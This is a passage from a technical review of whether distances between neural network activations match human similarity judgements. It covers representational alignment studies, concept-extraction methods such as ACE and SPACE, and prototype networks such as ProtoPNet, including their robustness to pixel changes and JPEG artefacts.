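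A linear transformation can only stretch, shrink, mix or discard what a layer already encodes. If it raises the score on new objects, the layer must already have contained the information people use, and the untransformed distance must have weighted it differently. The clearest case is CLIP, which agreed with people less than AlexNet did before the transformation and much more afterwards. The raw distance therefore ranked the two networks in the opposite order from how much of that information they encode.

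The weights in $W$ came from human judgements, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network uses the same features to produce its output. The result therefore doesn't show that the network itself treats two concepts as similar when $D_W$ between them is small.

Even after the transformation, the networks trained on captions or on billions of labelled images all reached only about 60% to 61%, although their training sets differed greatly in size. VICE, a statistical model that learns a vector for each object directly from the human answers, reached about 64%. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. The layer may lack those concepts, or it may encode them in a way that a linear transformation can't extract.

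Making distances agree better with human judgements on broad comparisons can also distort the distances between similar things. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found a trade-off between matching the THINGS answers and being useful for other tasks. Keeping each image's original neighbourhood largely intact helped, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the resulting activation space as better than the original on both counts.

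### Broad kinds, single categories and the boundary between them

The triplets in THINGS nearly always compare three different kinds of object. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, extended the work to finer comparisons and retrained the networks themselves. *Nature* published the study in November 2025.

Human answers for millions of new triplets would have been too expensive, so they built a "teacher" network to supply them:

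1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on images with captions, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS answers. They fitted it to estimated probabilities of each answer, so that it also learned where people are unsure. Its score rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They used the transformed vectors to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters.
3. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
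4. They calculated the teacher's probability for each possible odd one out.
5. They adjusted the weights of other networks, the "students", until their similarities gave similar probabilities. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values.

The students were tested on new answers from 473 people, five for each triplet. Coarse triplets showed images of three categories, fine triplets showed three images of one category, and class-boundary triplets showed two images of one category and one of another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each network agreed with the majority, before and after retraining.

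| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet with labels | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B, images with captions | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv1, ImageNet without labels | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2, a larger image set without labels | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
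| one person and the majority of the other four | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Individual people's answers are noisy on coarse triplets, as they were for the distorted patches, so the students' lead over people doesn't mean that the students understand similarity better.

Before retraining, ViT-L identified which two images shared a category nearly perfectly, but it did little better than chance at identifying which two of three categories were more alike. Neural collapse would produce a similar pattern, though the scores alone can't show how far ViT-L had collapsed. They do show that a distance can separate categories very well and still be almost useless for measuring how alike they are.

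#### Was the information already there?

Muttenthaler and colleagues also applied a linear transformation to each student's activations without changing the network. For SigLIP ViT-B, this alone raised the coarse score from 46.9% to 68.2%, nearly all of the gain from retraining. For ViT-L, it raised the score only from 35.5% to 41.8%. A different weighting is therefore a good explanation for SigLIP but not for ViT-L. The broad relations between categories were either missing from ViT-L's penultimate layer or too weak to recover from answers about 1,854 objects.

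A second comparison separates the effect of the human answers from the effect of copying a strong teacher. When ViT-L learned from the same teacher without the human-fitted transformation, it reached 57.8% on coarse triplets and made about two-thirds of its full gain. SigLIP ViT-B made about a fifth of its full gain this way, and DINOv2 got worse. The human answers therefore mattered in every case, but much of ViT-L's improvement came from the teacher, which had learned from captions.

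After retraining, images of the same basic category were generally closer together, and images from different broad categories, such as animals and plants, were farther apart. In the smaller ViT-B, for example, photographs of lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, they were closer to other animals. When a retrained network and an unaligned baseline gave different answers, every participant's judgements matched the retrained network's more often.

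Response times also give some evidence about the size of the differences, not only their order. A network's uncertainty is high when its three similarities are nearly equal, and people are presumably less certain when they take longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between network uncertainty and response time was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. The later correlation is moderate and appeared only after training on estimates of human uncertainty, so it doesn't support reading the original distances as amounts of conceptual difference.

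### Similarity between words

For words, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared activation vectors with a different measure, the overlap between sets of "expert neurons". They used three sizes of Pythia, the family of language models in which Skean and colleagues had found compressed middle layers. To find the expert neurons for "cat", they gave the model 400 sentences containing the word and 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They then measured how well each neuron's activation alone separated the two groups, and counted every neuron that scored above a fixed threshold as an expert.

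The similarity of two words is the number of experts they share, divided by the number that belong to either word. If "cat" has 100 experts, "dog" has 80 and they share 60, the result is 60/120, or 0.5. For 1,000 pairs of words, the researchers correlated human ratings of similarity with both this overlap and the cosine similarity of the words' vectors in the final hidden layer.

| | Correlation with human ratings |
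|---|---|
| expert neurons, 70 million weights | 0.70 |
| expert neurons, 1 billion weights | 0.77 |
| expert neurons, 12 billion weights | 0.79 |
| final-layer vectors, best result | 0.25 |
| agreement between people | 0.84 |

The difference is large, but it does not show that distances between activations are a poor measure in general. The expert method uses hundreds of sentences for each word and neurons throughout the model, while the vectors represent single words in the last layer, which is often not the best layer for meaning. A fairer test would average the vectors over the same sentences and include the middle layers.

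Fedzechkina and colleagues also represented each word as a list of numbers measuring how well each neuron detected it, and compared these lists by cosine similarity. The results correlated with human ratings about as strongly as overlap did. The angle between two vectors can thus match human judgement closely if the vectors contain the right quantities. Some of the agreement may come from the sentences themselves, since a sentence about cats may well mention dogs.

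#### The models' own associations

The distance between two words' activations could differ from people's judgements and still describe how the model itself treats the words. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models and 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and chose the two most related to it. Over 313 rounds, each noun appeared with every other noun once. In the second task, the model produced any five words it associated with the noun, and repeated this 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses.

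The researchers compared these similarities with the cosine similarity of the nouns' activation vectors in every layer. They first subtracted the average vector, because the vectors in a language model tend to point in roughly the same direction, which makes all the cosines high. This step is unnecessary for Euclidean distance, because subtracting the same vector from two activations doesn't change the distance between them.

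The choices among 16 words matched the activations substantially better than the free associations did. The choices also helped predict the similarity of activations for words left out of the fitting, beyond what standard word vectors or the average of the other models could predict. The distances therefore partly reflect how a particular model behaves, not just facts about English that any model would learn.

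Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to the free responses, which are spread thinly over a huge vocabulary and rarely overlap. But the tasks also measure different things, since "leash" is a natural association for "dog" even though a leash isn't much like a dog.

### Can similarity be a distance at all?

All of these comparisons assume that one fixed number can describe how alike two things are. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity breaks the rules that any distance must follow:

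- A distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.
- A distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. But Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of its location, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, while Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.
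- A distance between two points doesn't depend on other points. But when people chose which country was most like Austria, they favoured Sweden over Hungary if Poland was the third option, and Hungary over Sweden if it was Norway.

Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of two objects and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

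$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

The three terms stand for the features that $a$ and $b$ share, those that only $a$ has, and those that only $b$ has. Suppose someone knows 5 features of North Korea and 20 of China, 4 of which are shared. If $f$ counts features and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.5 − 1.6 = 1.9. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 8 − 0.1 = −4.1.

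The overlap of expert neurons also compares sets, and it is a special case of a ratio that Tversky gave as an alternative to this formula. But the overlap weights both sets equally, so it is symmetric, and 1 minus the overlap satisfies the triangle inequality. The overlap's success with word pairs is therefore not evidence that similarity can't be a distance.

One reply to Tversky is that a distance can still approximate similarity within a fixed context. Let the context $c$ determine a weight $w_i(c)$ for each feature:

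$$D_c^2=\sum_i w_i(c)\,\Delta_i^2$$

While the context stays the same, this is an ordinary Euclidean distance in a stretched space. In the example of the three countries, people change the weights halfway through. Jamaica and Cuba are at distance 0 if only location counts, and Cuba and Russia are at distance 0 if only politics counts. With equal weights for both features, each of those distances is 1 and the distance from Jamaica to Russia is 1.41, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

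The odd-one-out task avoids some of Tversky's objections. People do not compare one object to another in a set direction, so the task cannot reveal an asymmetry. The third object provides a context, but that context changes from one triplet to the next. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* therefore treats the similarity of two images as the chance that people pair them, averaged over many third images.

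Fixed similarities work well for this kind of average. VICE gives each object one vector, whatever the other two objects are, and its accuracy is still about 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Context must therefore have a fairly small effect on judgements of randomly chosen triplets, or at least one that is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between people.

Context affects people's similarity judgements more when it specifies what to compare, as when Wang and colleagues asked about one aspect of an image at a time. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context as one limitation of their retrained networks.

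## Grouping image segments into concepts

Some explanation methods use the distance in place of a human judge of similarity. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced an early example, called ACE. ACE takes a trained image classifier and photographs of one class, such as police vans, and returns groups of image segments, such as tyres or logos, with a score for how much each group matters to the prediction. Ghorbani et al. call each group a concept, but its segments are only known to have nearby activation vectors until someone checks what they share.

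### From 50 photographs to a few clusters

For the class "police van", the procedure works as follows:

1. Take 50 training photographs of police vans.
2. Divide each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with a program that follows boundaries of colour and brightness. Large segments can contain whole objects, while small ones contain parts or textures.
3. Enlarge every segment to the network's input size and fill the empty space around it with grey.
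4. Run the segments through Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and record their activations in "mixed_8", a late layer.
5. Sort the activation vectors into 25 clusters by Euclidean distance.
6. Keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and discard the rest as outliers.
7. Discard clusters that have too few members or come from too few photographs.
8. Score how important each remaining cluster is for predicting "police van".

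Step 6 keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments from the 50 photographs. This makes the clusters cleaner but leaves only the most typical segments in them. Step 7 removes incidental content, such as a patch of grass that appears in one photograph, but it can keep a cluster of asphalt, which appears in almost every photograph of a police van.

The sorting in step 5 uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with 25 centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With $a_i$ for the vector of segment $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ for the centre of its cluster, each round reduces the sum

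$$\sum_i\lVert a_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

K-means therefore tends to group by the features that contribute most to the distance. The layer from the introduction encodes "dog" with scale 2 and "outdoors" with scale 3. If two clusters separate outdoor from indoor photographs, the average squared distance from the photographs to their cluster's centre is 1. If they separate dogs from cats, it is 2.25. K-means would produce the first division, which mixes dogs and cats. ACE reduces this problem by cutting segments out of their surroundings and by comparing only segments from one class.

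K-means also returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain natural groups. In one class, ACE treated wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently or the three should be merged.

#### Which layer

Ghorbani and colleagues tried Euclidean distance in several layers of Inception-V3. They write that earlier layers are better at grouping similar textures and colours, later layers are better at grouping objects, and "mixed_8" is the best compromise. ACE needs a compromise because it uses a single layer to group segments of all three sizes, from scraps of asphalt to whole wheels.

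They give no measurements for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much depends on it. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses the same three segment sizes but by default groups the segments into 10 clusters in the layer "mixed4c". Users can change these settings. The same segments can group differently in different layers, so the list of ACE concepts for a class depends on the chosen layer and number of clusters.

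### What people saw in the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the groups to be coherent, meaningful to people and important to the network. They tested the first two properties with 30 participants.

In a test of coherence, participants saw six images at a time and were asked which one was conceptually different. Fifteen questions used ACE's groups and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. Participants answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

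The test shows that ACE's groups look coherent, but not that ACE groups images better than people do. Both scores are close to the maximum, and the 2-point difference is only 0.3 questions out of 15. ACE also had an advantage because it kept only the most typical segments, while a hand-labelled concept can include unusual examples.

Participants compared four segments from one ACE group with four random segments from the same class, and picked the ACE group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words together accounted for 77% of the answers.

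Participants agreed only moderately on what to call each group. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Another group could be named "bike", "wheel" or "motorbike", which are different things. Participants saw each segment with the photograph it came from, so some may have named the whole object instead of the part. Whatever the reason, people can recognise that segments belong together without agreeing on the concept they share.

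### Whether the network uses the clusters

A coherent cluster only shows that the layer gives some similar-looking segments similar activations. The rest of the network may not use what those segments have in common, so ACE needs separate evidence that a concept is important. For example, asphalt segments form a coherent cluster, but ACE found that asphalt is not important for predicting "police van", whereas the lettering "Police" is.

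#### The importance score

ACE takes its importance score from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* under the name Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of a concept's examples from those of random images. The direction $v$ perpendicular to its decision boundary, pointing towards the examples, then represents the concept. For a photograph $x$ with activation vector $a(x)$, let $h$ be the function that computes the score for "police van" from that vector. The sensitivity of the prediction to the concept is

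$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

$S(x)$ is the rate at which the "police van" score rises when the activation vector moves slightly in the direction $v$. The TCAV score is the fraction of police-van photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If a tyre direction raises the "police van" score in 45 of 50 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Random directions should average 0.5, so researchers repeat the calculation with different random images and test whether the concept's scores differ from those of random directions.

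The score counts how often the effect is positive and ignores its size. A direction that raises the prediction slightly in every photograph scores 1, while one that raises it strongly in 60% of them scores 0.6. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a concept's direction can also be inconsistent between layers, dependent on where the concept appears in the image, or entangled with other concepts. For instance, a direction learned from tyres might partly represent dark, round shapes in general, and the score would not show this.

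#### Adding and removing segments

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the scores by changing the images. They divided 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes into segments and assigned each segment to the concept with the nearest examples in "mixed_8". They then added or removed segments one concept at a time, starting with the most important. Adding only the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the network's original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

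This test is better evidence than coherence or the importance score because it measures how the prediction changes. Ghorbani and colleagues also ran it with the concepts in random and in reverse order, since removing almost any large part of a photograph would reduce accuracy. These comparisons control for the number of concepts but not for their area. If the most important concepts tend to cover more of the picture, part of their effect comes from size.

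The test also can't show which property of a segment matters. Removing a zebra's flank removes its outline, stripes and colours at once. In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly. It could recognise a zebra from patches of skin without the animal's shape, much as the classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues tested could often recognise objects from texture alone. ACE had found something the network uses, but naming it "zebra" would overstate how abstract it is.

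ACE's most useful findings may be the ones people don't expect. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked.

### How a result about patches became a claim about late layers

Ghorbani and colleagues justify using distance by citing Zhang and colleagues' study of distorted patches. They say it showed that Euclidean distance "in the activation space of final layers is an effective perceptual similarity metric". But Zhang and colleagues combined several layers and ignored the lengths of the activation vectors. Their participants also compared each patch only with versions of itself, whereas ACE compares segments from different photographs.

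Later work repeated the claim. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* that previous work shows Euclidean distance in "the latent space" (activation space) to be an effective measure of perceptual similarity. They leave out the earlier mention of the final layers, and a footnote gives cosine similarity as the other common option. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) write in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* that previous work has shown Euclidean distance to be "highly predictive of perceptual similarity", close to the patch study's wording.

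| | Layer | Distance | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | several convolutional layers together | Euclidean, after giving the vector at each position length 1 | an image patch and its damaged copies |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | "mixed_8" | Euclidean | segments of different photographs of one class |
| Zhao, Xu and colleagues | one layer with few dimensions | Euclidean | patches of many photographs |
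| O'Mahony and colleagues | "Mixed 7b", averaged over positions | Euclidean | whole photographs that strongly activate the same neuron |

None of the three later methods uses the distance that people's judgements supported or makes the same kind of comparison. Their distances may still work well, but showing that requires other evidence.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues warn that patches close together in activation space may not form a concept that makes sense to people. Their system therefore uses activations to place similar-looking patches near one another on a screen, and a person labels some of them as examples or counterexamples of a concept. A small network then learns to recognise the concept from the activations. This network can rely on a feature that contributes little to the distance, so the distance mainly affects how quickly the person finds good examples.

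O'Mahony and colleagues rely on the distance more heavily. They study neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as one in Inception-V3 that responds to both apples and sports. They take the 100 photographs that activate a neuron most, cluster them by the Euclidean distance between their hidden activations, and remove outliers. They then average the activations in each cluster to get a direction for each concept. For the Inception-V3 neuron, this left 52 photographs in two clusters, one of apples and one of sports scenes. They dropped a third group, three photographs with net-like patterns, because it was too small.

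The number of concepts the method finds depends on a distance threshold that the user sets. For one neuron that responded to underwater scenes, the method separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral at a lower threshold and merged them at a higher one.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested their results on eight people, three of whom were experts in the field. All eight found the odd image out in all four questions, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. Unlike the patch study, this test provides direct evidence that some clusters in "Mixed 7b" look coherent, but it covers only eight neurons. The odd image also came from another concept found for the same neuron, which makes it easy to spot if the neuron responds to things as different as apples and sports.

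### Enlarged segments

Before ACE measures any distance, it enlarges each segment to fill the network's input and fills the space around it with grey. A compact segment that covers one eightieth of a photograph is enlarged about nine times in each direction. This turns fine grain into broad blotches, and the grey filling adds an outline that wasn't in the photograph. ACE then computes the activation vector from this altered picture. Ghorbani and colleagues say that enlargement worked well in practice, but that the distance works best for classifiers that are robust to changes of scale and proportion.

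Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, developed a variant of ACE for factory inspection, where size often matters. For example, a small hole in a metal part may be intended while a larger one is a defect. SPACE cuts photographs into equal squares. To avoid resizing a square, it fills the network's input with repeated copies of it. It keeps only the 10% of squares in each photograph that contribute most to the prediction. It then reduces the activation vectors to 30 dimensions and clusters them by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, finds dense regions and does not require the number of clusters in advance.

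Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared the two methods on three network architectures, each trained ten times on every image collection. They used the layer just before the final classifier and judged by eye whether each concept showed the defect that defined the class. The table gives the average percentage of concepts that did. The ACE segments have the three original sizes, and the range for SPACE covers several sizes of square.

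| | Network | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| cracks in concrete | DenseNet-121 | 45 | 94–100 |
| | ResNet-18 | 63 | 86–89 |
| | VGG-16 | 83 | 87–95 |
| coloured marks on metal nuts | DenseNet-121 | 36 | 43–100 |
| | ResNet-18 | 23 | 70–100 |
| | VGG-16 | 37 | 57–100 |
| coloured marks on leather | DenseNet-121 | 9 | 53–100 |
| | ResNet-18 | 11 | 13–45 |
| | VGG-16 | 11 | 38–58 |

SPACE did better in every row, but the table does not show how much of the difference is due to enlargement, because SPACE also changes the segment shape, the distance and the clustering algorithm. A large part of its advantage probably comes from selecting the most influential squares before clustering, which removes most of the plain concrete. ACE returns clusters of plain concrete, which then have to be filtered out using the importance score.

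The importance scores are better evidence that ACE's altered segments misrepresent what the network responds to. In one network that detected cracks with 99.9% accuracy, most of the ACE concepts that contained cracks had importance scores close to 0. A crack that has been cut out, padded and enlarged probably no longer activates the network as a crack in a whole photograph does. Otherwise, the scores would mean that making a photograph's activations more like those of cracks almost always lowered the network's output for "cracked". ACE also compares these segments with whole random photographs, so its linear classifier could learn to detect the padding instead of the concept. SPACE avoids this by making its random examples from tiled squares too.

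The results for leather suggest that enlarging the segments can affect the clusters as well as the scores. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues divided the photographs into 80 segments, at most 4% of ACE's concepts showed the coloured marks. They explain that enlargement amplifies the shape of the segments, so the segments in a cluster have their shape in common. If so, two segments would be close together because they had similar outlines, whatever they showed.

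Tiling has drawbacks too. It creates seams between the copies, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE if a collection already contains similar breaks. Squares smaller than the relevant features also give poor results. For everyday photographs, ignoring size can be an advantage. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE grouped two car windows together, as a person would, although one was twice as large as the other.

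### When clusters follow the scene

If a network is trained without labels, the largest distances between its activations may have little to do with what kind of object a picture shows. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, examined a network trained only to remove noise from ImageNet pictures. Image generators use such networks to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The researchers averaged each of the middle block's 512 channels over all positions and clustered the resulting vectors with k-means.

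The clusters followed what the paper calls "the gist of the scene". One contained various circular objects, another athletes or dogs on grass, and another sea creatures against blue. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than brand. Averaging over positions should have removed layout information, but some remained. Convolutional networks pad the edges of an image with zeros, so deep channels can respond differently to a large shape depending on how close it is to the edge.

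Kadkhodaie and colleagues also started k-means from the average vector of each ImageNet class, which should have made the classes easy to recover. Instead, the algorithm reassigned the pictures and produced similar scene-based clusters. In this layer, an object's class must therefore account for less of the distance than the overall appearance of the scene.

They also report that the centres of neighbouring clusters were at least two standard deviations apart, while the ImageNet classes overlapped more. This is weak evidence of natural groups, because k-means is designed to produce compact clusters. If it splits a single bell-shaped distribution down the middle, the centres of the two halves are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, using the standard deviation within each half.

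Even so, distances in this network reflected differences between images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated sets of new images, with all the images in a set sharing one activation vector, and found that the farther apart two vectors were, the more their sets differed. Across random pairs of vectors, the ratio between the squared difference of the sets and the squared Euclidean distance varied by a factor of only 2.9. A distance can therefore closely reflect what a network distinguishes without matching the categories people use.

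ACE works with a classifier trained to separate object classes, so its clusters need not follow scene layout in the same way. But applying ACE's clustering step to a denoiser would also produce coherent groups. People might well pass the odd-one-out test on these groups, because pictures of dogs on grass, for example, look alike.

### Alternatives to clustering by distance

Many newer methods break activation vectors down into parts instead of sorting them into groups. *FACE* (2025) describes a family of such methods, which includes ICE, CRAFT and FACE itself. They use non-negative matrix factorisation. Let $A$ be a table with one row of activations for each image region. The method looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

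$$A\approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one region. A region that shows a tyre on asphalt can therefore be assigned some of both concepts, whereas k-means puts it in one cluster. K-means is a restricted version of the same formula, in which each row of $U$ contains one 1 and the rest zeros, and the rows of $V$ are the cluster centres.

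Factorisation is still sensitive to scale. It usually minimises the squared Euclidean distance between $A$ and $UV$, so a feature with large activations affects the result more than one with small activations, even if the smaller one determines the prediction. FACE addresses this by also requiring the concepts to preserve the network's predictions.

ACE scored substantially lower than the three factorisation methods in tests that add and remove concepts, using ResNet-34 and 10,000 ImageNet images, and FACE did best overall. The comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering, because ACE also divides images differently. *FACE* attributes part of ACE's weakness to its segments, which can fragment objects and introduce artificial edges.

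*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) criticises ACE for choosing segments without regard to the network and for relying on rules of thumb to discard clusters. Its method also clusters activation vectors, but it describes each vector as a combination of a few others and groups vectors that help to describe one another. For example, (1, 0) is nearer to (0, 1) than to (10, 0), but this method would group it with (10, 0) because the two lie on the same line. The results of *SSCCD* indicate that a concept can occupy several dimensions of the activation space, in which case neither a cluster centre nor a single direction would describe it fully.

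## Explaining a prediction by its nearest examples

Some methods explain a single prediction by showing similar examples. For example, when a network labels a photograph "woodpecker", the explanation shows training photographs, or parts of them, with nearby activation vectors. With clustering methods such as ACE, researchers have to check separately whether the network uses what the nearby segments share. Prototype networks avoid part of this problem because they compute the prediction from the distances.

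### Comparing a bird with stored parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It stores ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the activation vector of a small part of a training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head. ProtoPNet classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 activation vectors, one for each position.
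2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet calculates the Euclidean distance to all 49 vectors and converts each distance into a similarity score.
3. It keeps the highest of the 49 scores, which also shows where in the photograph the best match is.
4. It multiplies the scores by a weight for each prototype and species, adds them up, and chooses the species with the highest total.

If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and the vector at some position, the similarity score is

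$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when $d$ is 0. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the score is about 9.2 at distance 0, 4.6 at distance 0.1, 0.69 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 10, so only very close matches add much to the total.

For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet gave the head a score of 6.5 and the wing a score of 4.4. With the same $\varepsilon$, these scores correspond to distances of 0.04 and 0.11. All activations in this layer lie between 0 and 1, so two vectors of 128 numbers, the shortest length Chen and colleagues considered, can be up to 11.3 apart. The head and its prototype are almost the same point in activation space, and a small shift could change the score considerably.

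Training shapes these distances so that they separate the species. Besides penalising wrong answers, it reduces a cluster cost, which pulls parts of each photograph towards prototypes of its own species:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z\in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

Here $Z_i$ contains the 49 activation vectors of photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ contains the prototypes of its species. A separation cost pushes all 49 vectors away from the prototypes of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training photograph of its species, so that the explanation can show a real part of a bird.

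ProtoPNet was built on six standard networks and compared with the same networks without prototypes. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Deciding by distance lost little accuracy, with results between 3.5 points lower and 2.9 points higher than the original network's.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same concept, but they do not count how often this happens. In one of their examples, the nearest patches are all heads of black-footed albatrosses. The only labels used in the training objective are species labels, so if one albatross's head and another's wing both moved close to the same prototype, the cluster cost would fall just as it would for two heads.

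### Small changes and JPEG compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if patches with nearby activations look alike, and vice versa. They trained ProtoPNet on the same bird photographs and found exceptions in both directions.

To test the first statement, they chose a prototype that matched a sensible part of a photograph, such as the bird's head. A search algorithm adjusted the pixels to raise the prototype's score elsewhere and lower it at the original position. It could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for people to see. In one example, the prototype of a head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head, although the network still named the right species.

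They tested the search on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. It succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18 and 93.0% with one based on ResNet-34. The criterion was lenient, because one success in five was enough and the new position only had to score higher than the old one, whose score the search had also lowered. But the scores in the published examples were also very high in absolute terms. A small distance therefore does not guarantee a visible resemblance, although the counterexamples here came from a deliberate search.

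In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as low-quality JPEG files. JPEG compression leaves faint patterns that people hardly notice. After training, they compared the prototype scores of test photographs of these species with and without compression. In their examples, the scores dropped sharply without compression, and other prototypes often became the best matches.

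The table shows the accuracy of these networks and of others that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with a remedy described below. "Compressed" means the test photographs of the 100 chosen species were compressed as in the first training set.

| Accuracy (%) | Half the species compressed in training: compressed test | Original test | Random compression in training: compressed test | Original test |
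|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the chosen species. If the two halves contain the same number of photographs, accuracy on the chosen species fell by 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, which was reasonable given their training data. But the explanation still showed one bird's head beside another's. A viewer would assume that the heads were similar in shape or colour, when much of the closeness came from the JPEG patterns.

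Real collections are unlikely to divide so neatly, but a weaker version could easily occur, for example if most medical images of one disease came from the same hospital's scanner.

#### What reduced the problem

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to counter the deliberate changes with adversarial training, which shows the network images altered in this way during training. The success rate of the changes fell to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and 27.0% with ResNet-34. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34, which is too large a loss for most uses.

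The remedy for compression took much less effort. The researchers compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever the species, so that compression no longer predicted the label. As the table shows, accuracy was then nearly the same with and without compression. Compression also affected the prototype scores less, but some of the effect remained. This remedy requires knowing which irrelevant feature to vary.

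### Prototypes that match one kind of part

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) attributes the mismatch to how earlier methods train their prototypes. If every drawing that contains a sun or a dog is labeled "happy", a network could learn one prototype that matches both, because the loss terms only require drawings with the same label to be near the same prototypes. The sun and the dog would then be close in activation space without looking alike.

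PIP-Net therefore also learns from pairs of altered copies of one photograph, such as two versions with different colours. The alterations are ones that a person would ignore. At each position, the network divides a total of 1 among all prototypes, and the share of a prototype replaces the distance as the similarity score. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the lists of shares for the same patch in the two copies, training reduces

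$$-\log(z'\cdot z'')$$

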